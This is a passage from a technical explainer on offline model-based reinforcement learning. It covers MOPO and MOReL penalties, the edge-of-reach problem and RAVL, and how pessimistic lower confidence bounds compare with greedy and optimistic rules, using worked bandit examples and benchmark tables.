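Yu and colleagues wanted the policy to be free to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, so they tested MOPO on tasks that the dataset didn't contain. One task was to make a simulated cheetah jump while running, using recordings of it learning to run. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. Another task was to make a four-legged robot run at an angle, using recordings of it running straight ahead. MOPO scored slightly above the best recorded episode at 30 degrees, nearly matched it at 45, and failed at 60 and 90. So the penalty lets the policy go beyond the data, but only to a limited extent.

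The penalty mattered much more on some tasks than on others. Without it, the average score on the jumping task fell to −981, with enormous variation between runs, and the score for running at an angle fell from 2,531 to 19. But on recordings of the cheetah's ordinary training, the agent scored 6,409 without the penalty and 6,406 with it.

### What happens when the model is perfect

If model error were the only problem, an agent with a perfect model should do well without any penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. This makes uncertainty, and therefore the penalties, zero everywhere. They ran MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises disagreement among dynamics models and was then among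 the strongest available, and RAVL, their own remedy.

The table gives D4RL scores, scaled so that an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data also include recordings of an expert.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
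| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

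MOBILE's average score falls from 96.7 to 38.5 when the true dynamics replace its learned model. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with true dynamics, and that description fits five of the nine datasets. Scores mostly hold up on HalfCheetah and on one Hopper dataset, though the Hopper result varies widely between runs. Walker2d scores fall by more than 80 points, and model error can't explain the drop because the true dynamics have no error.

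### Values that no update corrects

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the length of the rollouts. MOPO and its successors start each rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps (at most 5 in MOPO), because a learned model's errors tend to build up over longer rollouts. But the lower-bound argument adds up the error over every step the policy will ever take.

The agent learns its Q-values from the transitions in these short rollouts:

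$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

Each backup updates the value at s using the value at s′. A state that appears only at the end of rollouts is used as s′ and never as s, so the agent keeps using its value without ever correcting it. Sims and colleagues call this an edge-of-reach state. With rollouts of k steps, it is a state that some policy can reach from the recorded states in exactly k steps but none can reach sooner.

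Suppose a shelf in the warehouse is five steps from the nearest place the driver visited, and rollouts last five steps. A rollout can reach the shelf only on its last step, so no number of rollouts will include an action taken there. Even if the model is perfectly accurate about the shelf, the agent's value for it comes from a Q-network that was never trained on those actions.

A dynamics model lets the agent try the unfamiliar actions that cause errors in Q-learning on recorded transitions. But when the rollouts are cut short, the backups use value estimates for unfamiliar states instead.

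The error at the edge spreads back to earlier states. With five-step rollouts and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 100 at the last state adds about 96 to the estimate at the first imagined one. The policy learns to head for whichever edge state has the highest estimated value. Because a single network produces all the values, raising the estimates for earlier states tends to raise the estimate at the edge too, which raises the next round of targets.

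Sims and colleagues reproduced this in a toy problem where each action shifts a point on a plane and the agent's model of these shifts is exact. Rollouts started in a central square and lasted 10 steps, while full episodes lasted 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to aim at places it had never visited, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved the point toward an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the rewards. The agent learned the task when the researchers inserted correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

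Results from a toy environment with exact dynamics don't show which problem matters more when the model is learned, so Sims and colleagues also checked the rewards in learned models. Without a penalty, Q-values on Walker2d rose beyond 10 billion. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to a discounted return of 100 times its size, so the model would have had to predict rewards of about 100 million per step to produce those values. The sampled rewards stayed below 10, and their average on Walker2d was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. Because rewards below 10 can't add up to a discounted return above 1,000, the explosion also can't have come from the model predicting impossible next states. Model errors can still greatly reduce an agent's real return, even when they are far too small to make its values explode.

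### Moving the pessimism to the values

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on model uncertainty. It trains several Q-networks, 10 for most tasks, and each backup uses the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_i Q^i(s',\pi(s'))$$

The Q-networks tend to agree at states where they receive updates, so taking the lowest estimate changes the value little. At edge-of-reach states, where they receive no updates, their estimates can differ, and the lowest can be much lower than the rest. An extra term in training keeps the networks from becoming too alike. In experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, small ensembles of Q-networks had done poorly as a guide to recorded actions, but the ensemble in RAVL has an easier task. The agent's current policy, or a recent version of it, chooses the actions throughout the rollouts, so the ensemble mainly has to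 flag unfamiliar states.

With the true dynamics, RAVL averages 96.0 on the nine datasets. The researchers retuned one of its settings for this test, while MOBILE had no penalty left to tune, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 90 points. With learned models, RAVL averages 93.8, close to MOBILE's 96.7. So on these tasks an agent can do nearly as well as the best penalised method without a penalty for model error, though it still needs pessimism about values.

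Sims and colleagues think the older penalties helped mostly by accident, because models are less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations are modest, so the penalties may also have corrected for model error, as intended. On the jumping task, Yu and colleagues tried a penalty equal to the model's actual error, which can only be measured with a simulator. It scored 3,819, nearly as much as MOPO, while the version without a penalty averaged below zero. For tasks where the agent sees camera images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on model uncertainty alongside RAVL because it improved the results. They also concede that models of the standard D4RL robots are highly accurate, which makes these robots a poor test of whether model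 error does harm.

### Whether the finding reaches MOReL

Sims and colleagues list MOReL among the methods whose penalty vanishes under true dynamics, and they take their results to cover it. But they ran MOBILE's procedure, and MOReL's planner evaluates rollouts differently, which matters for whether the results carry over. Kidambi and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when the rollouts containing it earn more than expected. This method scores a rollout mainly by the rewards along the way, whereas MOPO relies on an estimated value for the state where a short rollout stops. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes Kidambi and colleagues' claim that MOReL doesn't need severely truncated rollouts.

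With the true dynamics and no unknown state-action pairs, MOReL would amount to ordinary policy-gradient learning in a correct simulator, and there is no obvious reason its performance would collapse. This is an inference from how the planner works, because Sims and colleagues didn't test it. If it is right, model error is still the most likely explanation for the decline that Kidambi and colleagues saw when they removed the halt state.

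Adding the halt state to a MOPO-style training loop does not prevent the edge-of-reach problem. A rollout that ends in HALT has a fixed final value, but one that runs out of steps first still depends on an estimate.

### How well uncertainty measures track real error

Three years before the edge-of-reach paper, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the penalties measured model error at all. They trained policies without a penalty and kept those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each imagined step in the real simulator, from the same state with the same action, to find the model's true error.

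Each measure's score is its rank correlation with the model's error, where 1 means the measure puts the steps in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation. MOPO's predicted spread scored 0.58 on HalfCheetah and 0.73 on Hopper. MOReL's largest disagreement between two networks scored 0.58 and 0.75. The ordinary standard deviation of the ensemble, which neither method used, scored slightly higher, at 0.61 and 0.79. On HalfCheetah data recorded by other policies, all three measures scored about 0.8. So on HalfCheetah, the measures were less reliable for policies that exploit the model, which are the policies the penalties are meant to prevent.

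A hard halt requires a yes-or-no decision, which is harder to get right. Lu and colleagues tested how well each measure identified the 1% of steps with the largest errors. MOReL's measure ranked one of these steps above an ordinary one 93% of the time. But because these steps are so rare, only about a quarter of the steps it flagged, averaged over possible thresholds, were among that 1%.

The measures were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting model error. MOReL's measure ranked a step from the 10% with the largest errors above an ordinary step 90% of the time, but it did so only 77% of the time for a step from the 10% farthest from the data. One known cause is that networks can represent very different inputs in nearly the same way. Lu and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why model-based methods succeed, since the agent can practise on steps that are unlike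 the data but still accurate. This is a weakness when an agent must stay near its data, because a low penalty doesn't mean that a state is familiar.

Lu and colleagues also found that MOPO did better with longer rollouts. They raised its average D4RL score from 34.2 to 49.0 by using 20-step rollouts, the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, and the same settings for all tasks. An automatic search over settings for each dataset reached 65.2 and chose rollouts of up to 47 steps. On two Hopper datasets, it combined rollouts of more than 40 steps with penalty weights of 37 and 39, where MOPO had used weights of at most 5. Lu and colleagues argue that model errors come in spikes, and that a rollout can recover from a spike if the penalty covers it. The edge-of-reach argument suggests another explanation, since longer rollouts leave fewer states that can be reached only at the final step.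 Lu and colleagues changed the penalty along with the length, so their results can't show which explanation is right. A later method, NEUBAY, keeps the long rollouts and drops the penalty.

In February 2026, Fang and colleagues published a method that cuts rollouts off at implausible predictions, using a different measure of plausibility. Their network assigns a number called energy to each combination of state, action and next state, low for transitions like those in the data and high for others. To train it, they compress a real next state into 5 or 10 numbers, disturb those numbers, and convert the result back into a fake next state close to the real one. The network is trained to give the fake a higher energy than the original. During a rollout, the program searches for a next state with low energy, and ends the rollout if the energy is still above a threshold after the search. A cut-off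 counts as 0, and the program keeps the value of continuing from falling below 0, so a cut-off is never valued above continuing.

On one HalfCheetah dataset, the energy correlated with the real prediction error at 0.79. Lu and colleagues reported corresponding correlations of at most 0.52 for policies exploiting a HalfCheetah model. But Fang and colleagues created their unfamiliar samples by adding noise to recorded ones, which is probably an easier test. They also tuned the threshold for each dataset, from −10 to 5, so a given energy doesn't indicate the same degree of unfamiliarity across datasets.

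Their method uses both a gradual penalty and the cut-off. It averaged 92.2 on three medium datasets, compared with 85.5 without the cut-off and 63.4 without the penalty. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from steps that look plausible enough to pass the cut-off. The preprint is unfinished, with a blank in its conclusion where the size of the improvement should be. Its overall D4RL average of 80.8 barely exceeds the 80.0 it lists for MOBILE.

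This penalty grows when the values computed with different dynamics models diverge, so it would disappear if every model were exact. Because the rollouts last at most five steps, the method should, by the reasoning of Sims and colleagues, fail with exact models much as MOBILE did. Fang and colleagues don't report a test with the true dynamics.

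## How do lower confidence bounds choose, and are they the best rule?

MOReL and MOPO estimate uncertainty from the predictions of several networks, with no guarantee that the estimate reflects the model's true error. An agent that can count its records has a better measure, because the average of n independent records has a known margin of error that shrinks as n grows. Subtracting this margin from the average gives a lower confidence bound, which the true value exceeds with high probability.

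### Three arms

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one step. The agent pulls one of several arms, as on a row of slot machines, and receives a reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the margin is 1/√n, and that the log contains these records:

| Arm | Trials | Mean reward | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
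| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| C | 25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A pessimistic agent picks the arm with the highest lower bound, which is A. A greedy agent compares means and an optimistic agent compares upper bounds, so both pick B.

Assume that A and C's true values equal their observed means. The pessimistic agent then earns 0.20 more than the other two if B is worth 0.50, and 0.25 less if B is worth 0.95. Four trials are too few to tell which is true. B would need 17 trials with the same mean before the pessimistic agent chose it.

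With a margin of 1/√n, chosen only for illustration, each lower bound holds at least 86% of the time. A margin of about 1.43/√n makes all three hold at once at least 95% of the time. A still has the highest lower bound, at 0.63, compared with 0.31 for C and 0.18 for B.

In a similar example with two arms, the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the rule's success partly to trust in the dataset. The dataset contains many trials of the best arm, so the agent can estimate its reward reliably. The same trust hurts the agent when the dataset contains few trials of the best arm.

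### The most that a pessimistic choice can lose

The main argument for lower confidence bounds takes three terms, and Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, set it out cleanly. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π and V̂(π) its lower bound, and suppose that every lower bound holds, so that V̂(π) ≤ V(π) for all policies. The agent picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound. Its loss against the best policy π\* is

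$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The second bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The third can't be positive either, because a lower bound never exceeds the true value. So the loss is at most the first bracket, the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound. In the three-arm example, this limit is 0.05 if A is the best arm and 0.55 if B is. The actual losses are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

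A well-tried arm that is good but not the best also limits the loss. A theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) implies that, for every arm, the loss is at most that arm's shortfall from the best arm plus twice its margin. The arm with the smallest total therefore sets the limit. If B is worth 0.95, arm A limits the loss to 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35.

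For a greedy agent, the third bracket can be large, as when B has a mean of 0.90 and a true value of 0.50, which makes it 0.40. Any badly estimated policy might have the highest estimate, so Buckman and colleagues conclude that a naive method may need informative data about every policy to guarantee a good result.

The same steps in reverse give a guarantee for an optimistic agent. Its loss is at most the gap between the upper bound and the true value of the arm it picks. For B that gap is 0.45 or 0.90, and it doesn't narrow offline because the agent collects no new records, as with R-max and door 7.

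### Pessimism over many steps

When actions have later consequences, the agent needs a lower bound on everything that follows. Jin and colleagues proposed pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) for this. It applies to tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. PEVI sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards. At each step h it does the following:

1. For every state and action, estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, and compute a margin Γ for that estimate.
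2. Subtract the margin.
3. Raise the result to 0 if it is negative, and cut it to H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay, if it is higher.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.
5. Record that result as the state's value, for use at step h − 1.

Suppose a corridor forks, with the left branch leading to a room with arms A, B and C, and the right branch to a room with a single arm D, which has 400 trials and a mean of 0.75. The log contains 100 trips down each branch, and the trips themselves give no reward. With the same illustrative margin, the left room is worth 0.65 and the right room 0.70. Subtracting a margin of 0.10 for each branch leaves 0.55 and 0.60, so the agent turns right. A greedy agent compares 0.90 with 0.75 and turns left. PEVI backs up the left room's value of 0.65 instead of B's average of 0.90, so B's high average doesn't draw the agent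 left at the fork.

The margin must cover the error of one backup. Write 𝔹 for the exact Bellman backup and 𝔹̂ for the one that the agent estimates from data. Jin and colleagues call Γ a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for all states, actions and steps at once. Both backups start from the agent's own next-step values, so the margin doesn't have to cover errors in later steps. Those steps have margins of their own.

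To see what the margin achieves, let ι(s, a) be the exact backup minus the agent's Q-value, which is the amount by which the agent undervalues a pair. The loss of any policy that the agent derives from its Q-values then splits exactly into three sums:

$$-\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]\;+\;\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]\;+\;\sum_{h}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]$$

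The first sum is the spurious correlation, the same effect that drew the warehouse robot to rarely used doors. It measures the overvaluation along the route the agent chose. The second sum is the intrinsic uncertainty, which measures the undervaluation along the best policy's route. The third is the optimisation error, which is never positive if the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

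For the three arms, the split looks like this:

| Rule and true value of B | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimisation error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Greedy, 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

If Γ is a valid uncertainty quantifier, ι always lies between 0 and 2Γ. The spurious correlation can then no longer add to the loss, and what remains is at most

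$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation is taken over the states and actions that the best policy visits in the real environment. Sparse data elsewhere don't raise the limit, even though the agent doesn't know in advance which policy is best. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property. It lets the agent beat the behaviour policy by a wide margin. For example, if a driver mostly took a poor route but also took the best one often enough, the records of the poor route do no harm. The proof holds however the data collector chooses actions, even maliciously, as long as the rewards and next states come from the real environment.

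### Margins without counts

Counting fails when there are too many states to visit each one repeatedly. Jin and colleagues work out the case of a linear problem, in which a known list of d features, φ(s, a), describes each state-action pair, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The agent fits the backup by regularised linear regression and uses the margin

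$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=\sum_{\tau}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top+I$$

where τ runs over the recorded trajectories, I is the identity matrix and β sets the scale. If each pair has a feature to itself, the square root is 1/√(n + 1), close to the margin for the three arms.

With shared features, a pair missing from the log can have a smaller margin than a pair in it. Suppose a driver took a bend 100 times at 1.2 metres per second and 100 times at 1.4, and the features are a constant and the speed. Ignoring the small regularisation term, the margin is 0.10β at both speeds. At 1.3, which he never drove, it is only 0.07β, because the records on both sides constrain the line between them. At 2.0 it is 0.50β. These margins are valid only if the relation really is a straight line. They measure uncertainty about the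 line's coefficients, so they would not change if the robot skidded at every speed above 1.5.

Dividing the margin by β and squaring the result gives roughly twice the information that one more record of the pair would provide about the unknown coefficients. A pessimistic agent therefore gives the largest penalties to the pairs that an exploring agent would learn the most from trying.

The guarantee for linear problems is the earlier limit with this margin put in:

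$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}\Big],\qquad \beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$$

Here K is the number of trajectories and c is an unspecified constant. If the data cover the best policy's route well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

Taken literally, this β is very large. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, a failure probability of 5% and c set to 1, a pair needs about seven million records before its margin drops below 20, the highest possible return. Until then, PEVI may value the pair at 0 regardless of what the records contain. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, analyse the version for countable states directly and use a margin of order H/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. With its constant also set to 1, this margin drops below 20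 after a dozen records.

A lower confidence bound can use the observed variance of the outcomes to refine its margin. If an action always leads to the same result, the part of the margin that shrinks as 1/√n disappears, where n is the number of records, and the rest shrinks as 1/n. An agent in a predictable environment can therefore be much less cautious with the same number of records. Deep networks have no formula of this kind, so many practical methods use the disagreement among an ensemble of Q-networks instead.

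PEVI deducts a margin in every state, while other pessimistic rules deduct a single margin from a policy's average value over all states. Li, Ma and Srebro compare such rules for single-step linear problems. They find PEVI's guarantee loose by comparison, but it holds whatever mix of states the agent later meets. Their preferred rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case in every class of problems they consider, while a more common rule can need d times as many records. But their measure of a problem's difficulty depends on the choice of axes for the features, so they still regard which pessimistic rule to use as an open question.

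### Every rule has the same worst case

None of this shows that pessimism beats the alternatives, because an upper limit on one rule's loss doesn't establish that other rules lose more. Jin and colleagues do prove a lower limit for all algorithms, and they describe pessimism as minimax optimal, much as Kidambi and colleagues had described MOReL. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a bandit problem to challenge that description in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

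They write all three rules as one formula. The agent picks the arm i with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's mean and nᵢ its number of trials. A negative α makes the agent pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. Rewards are noisy, with true means between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each arm and then ask how much each rule loses on average in the environment that suits it worst.

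Every possible rule loses at least some constant times 1/√n_min in its worst environment, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried arm. On the other side, for k arms and any α between −√(2 log(k/δ)) and +√(2 log(k/δ)), the loss is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{min}}}$$

with δ a failure probability that the theorem sets from k and n_min. The two limits differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. So the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal in this sense. (The upper limit is generous. For three arms it falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only when every arm has about 270 trials.)

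Suppose there are two arms, and the log determines the first arm's value almost exactly but contains only a few trials of the second. A pessimistic agent does worst when the second arm is better by about the size of the agent's margin, because it will usually refuse that arm. An optimistic agent does worst when the second arm is worse by about the same amount, because it will usually take it. The two agents lose about the same amount in their worst cases, so a criterion based only on the worst case can't separate them.

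### Where each rule wins

Individual environments do separate them. Number the arms from best to worst, and let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i falls short of the best. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule loses at most

$$\min_i\Big(\Delta_i+\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{n_i}\log\tfrac{k}{\delta}}\Big)+\delta$$

and the optimistic rule at most

$$\min_i\Big(\Delta_i+\max_{j>i}\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{n_j}\log\tfrac{k}{\delta}}\Big)+\delta$$

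The pessimistic rule needs only one good arm with many trials. The optimistic rule needs many trials of every arm worse than some good arm, so that no bad arm has a high upper bound. The greedy rule's limit is small only when both conditions hold, and in that case the other two rules also do well.

Suppose a log contains many trials of some arms and none of the rest. If it covers the good arms and no bad ones, the pessimistic agent chooses a good arm and the optimistic agent chooses an untried bad one. If it covers only the bad arms, the pessimistic agent chooses one of them, and the optimistic agent correctly tries something else. A company that has logged only failed strategies is in this second position, so it should not use lower confidence bounds to choose its next strategy.

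Proposition 1 in the paper counts how often each case comes up. Suppose that the log covers a random set of m arms out of k without limit, and contains one trial of each of the others. The limit on the pessimistic rule's loss is then lower than the limit on the optimistic rule's with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

Only the set of the m worst arms favours optimism, so the fraction of sets that favour it is one divided by the number of possible sets. The odds are even with two arms, but with ten arms and five covered, 251 of the 252 possible sets favour pessimism.

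That is a strong result for a weak assumption about the log, but it compares bounds on the losses, not the losses themselves, and real logs don't cover arms at random. A behaviour policy with some skill covers good arms more often than chance would, which helps pessimism further. A policy that avoided the best options, through habit or because they were new, makes pessimism do worse.

Xiao and colleagues checked the first gap with simulations. They used 100 arms with true means spaced 0.01 apart, the best being 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 1. They ran each rule 500 times on each dataset. In the first dataset, the best arm had 30% of the trials and the other 99 shared the rest equally, so the best arm had about 42 times as many trials as any other. In the second, the tenth-best arm had the 30%. The pessimistic rule lost least on both. In the third, the best arm had only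 0.01% of the trials, about a hundredth as many as each other arm, and in the fourth, the ten best arms had very few trials. The optimistic rule lost least on these two.

In further runs with two arms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each won in half of the environments. When the data covered a random half or quarter of the arms, the share of environments where the pessimistic rule won rose quickly towards 100% as the number of arms grew. All of these environments fit the theory's assumptions of independent arms and well-behaved noise, so the results confirm the formulas more than they test pessimism in practice.

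Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can nearly match the best rule in every environment, although online bandit algorithms achieve this in the long run. For any offline rule, there is an environment where it loses many times more than some other minimax-optimal rule, and the ratio of their losses grows without limit as the data grow.

The proof uses two mirrored environments, each with two arms. A rule that leans towards the first arm does better in one environment, a rule that leans towards the second does better in the other, and no single rule matches the better one in both. With 100 trials of each arm, the arms in this construction are worth 1 and 0, and the greedy rule picks the wrong one in fewer than one in a trillion logs. A rule that leans the right way is wrong even less often, so the ratio between their losses is large even though both losses are negligible. In practice,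 the choice of rule matters more for arms like B, which have too few trials for the agent to estimate their value well.

### The comparison that favours pessimism

If comparing rules by their worst case or environment by environment doesn't identify a best one, the choice depends on how to weigh environments against each other. Xiao and colleagues suggest dividing a rule's loss in each environment by that environment's difficulty, which they define as the error a sound method would make in estimating the best arm's value if it already knew which arm was best. The pessimistic rule's worst ratio is at most a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of trials. For some sequences of datasets, the ratios of the greedy and optimistic rules grow faster than any constant multiple of √(log n).

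The three arms illustrate this weighting if we use their margins as a proxy for difficulty. When A is the best arm, the log gives its value to within about 0.05, and the greedy agent's loss of 0.20 is four times that margin. When B is the best arm, the log gives its value only to within about 0.50, and the pessimistic agent's loss of 0.25 is half that margin. The criterion therefore weights a loss more heavily when the log has enough data to estimate the best arm's value precisely.

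This weighting comes close to assuming the answer, since it has the same form as the guarantee for pessimism. Xiao and colleagues call their result a characterisation of pessimism, and it doesn't show that everyone should weigh environments this way. Someone looking for a rare breakthrough, who minds missing B much more than wasting a pull, has good reason to reject the weighting.

It also removes the apparent contradiction with Jin and colleagues, whose lower limit is a ratio too. For any algorithm, they construct a linear problem and a dataset in which the expected loss, divided by the uncertainty along the best policy's route, is at least a fixed constant. PEVI's ratio never exceeds 2β, so no algorithm improves on its worst case by more than a factor that depends on the features, the horizon and a logarithm. The rules rank differently by this ratio than by raw loss with fixed trial counts.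 Jin and colleagues' remark that no other policy can do better applies to the worst case of the ratio, so it doesn't mean that PEVI finds the best choice for each dataset.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) reconciles the findings of Xiao and colleagues with another result favourable to pessimism in much the same way. Rashidinejad and colleagues had shown pessimism to be optimal over a wide range of problems, but they held fixed the single-policy concentrability, which limits how thinly the log may cover what the best policy does. This excludes environments where the best arm rarely appears in the log, which are the ones where optimism does better.

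Yin and Wang also made a stronger claim, a lower limit on the loss for each individual problem, which would have made their variance-based method nearly unbeatable on every one. Li, Ma and Srebro think the theorem is wrong and give a counterexample with two arms. The proof treats choosing the best arm as no easier than estimating its value, but a rough estimate is enough to tell that an arm worth about 0.9 is better than one worth about 0.1.

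### Replacing a policy that already works

In many applications, the first requirement of a new policy is that it do no worse than the old one. Sentenac and colleagues therefore measure loss against the behaviour policy as well as against the best arm. If the behaviour policy pulls the three arms in the proportions of the log, it earns 0.69 on average when B is worth 0.50 and just under 0.70 when B is worth 0.95. The pessimistic agent earns 0.70 in both cases. The greedy agent earns 0.19 less than the behaviour policy in the first case and 0.25 more in the second.

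The three-term argument covers this comparison too. If every true mean lies within its margin, a pessimistic agent falls short of any mixture of arms by at most twice the mixture's average margin. That average is small for the behaviour policy, because the arms it pulls most have the most records. In the example, the shortfall is at most 0.13. The case for pessimism is therefore clearest when someone wants to improve on current practice and can't accept doing worse.

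The case for pessimism weakens when the agent can keep learning after deployment. Suppose the agent chooses among the same three arms, updates its margins after every pull, and always receives a reward equal to the arm's true value. The pessimistic agent pulls A forever, because A's lower bound only rises. The optimistic agent starts with B. If B is worth 0.50, the optimistic agent spends some pulls on B and C before returning mostly to A, and after a thousand rounds its total reward is about 9 below the pessimistic agent's. If B is worth 0.95, it keeps pulling B and finishes 250 ahead.

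With a single round, the comparison is 0.20 against 0.25, and the optimistic agent has no time to use what it learns. Sentenac and colleagues therefore recommend lower confidence bounds for short deployments and upper ones for long deployments. For an agent that doesn't know how long it will run, they give an algorithm that starts pessimistic and becomes more optimistic as the rounds accumulate, and they prove that at any point it does nearly as well as the better of the two.

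## What must the dataset contain for pessimism to succeed?

An offline method that uses lower confidence bounds only needs a dataset with good coverage of the states and actions that the best policy visits. Without pessimism, an offline method's guarantee generally requires good coverage for every policy it might choose.

Jiang and Xie use a tree to show how demanding this is. Suppose a robot passes 20 forks in a row, each with two branches that never rejoin. This gives about a million routes, each of which is a policy. However the driver divides his trips among them, at least one route gets no more than a millionth of the trips, so no log of a practical size can cover all these policies well.

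### Coverage of one policy

Pessimism replaces this requirement with a condition on a single policy. Let d\*(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that the best policy spends on a state-action pair, and let dᵇ(s, a) be that pair's share of the log. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}$$

Suppose the best policy in the warehouse uses only four pairs:

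| State and action | Share of the best policy's time | Share of the log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, drive in | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
| Hall, door 3 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Corridor, straight on | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Loading bay, deliver | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Everything else | 0% | 53% | 0 |

C\* is 5, because of the loading bay. The 53% of the log that the best policy never uses adds nothing to the ratio. C\* can't fall below 1, and it equals 1 when the log has the same mix of pairs as the best policy's own trips. If the driver had never delivered at the loading bay, C\* would be infinite, however rarely the best policy went there. (MOReL's hitting-time bound can still be useful in that case, provided that the best policy reaches the missing pair late.)

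The ratio translates directly into a need for data. Take a problem with S states and one decision, and use the simple margin of 1/√n. In a log of N records, the best policy's pair in state s has at least N·d\*(s)/C\* records. The loss is at most twice the average margin along the best policy's route, so

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2\sum_s d^*(s)\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N\,d^*(s)}}\;=\;2\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}\sum_s\sqrt{d^*(s)}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{N}}$$

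The last step holds because the sum of the square roots is largest when all S shares are equal. Raising the ratio from 1 to 25 makes the limit five times as high. The limit shrinks only with the square root of N, so bringing it back down takes 25 times the data. If 10,000 records are enough at a ratio of 1, the agent needs 250,000 at a ratio of 25.

With a single state, the ratio is one divided by the best arm's share of the log. In the earlier log of 429 trials, it is 1.07 if arm A is best and 107 if arm B is best. The same log can be nearly ideal or very poor, depending on which arm is best, and the agent doesn't know that. In longer tasks, nobody can compute the ratio from the log, because the states that a policy visits depend on the unknown dynamics, as Jiang and Xie point out. An engineer therefore can't use the ratio to check a dataset in advance.

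### From expert logs to broad ones

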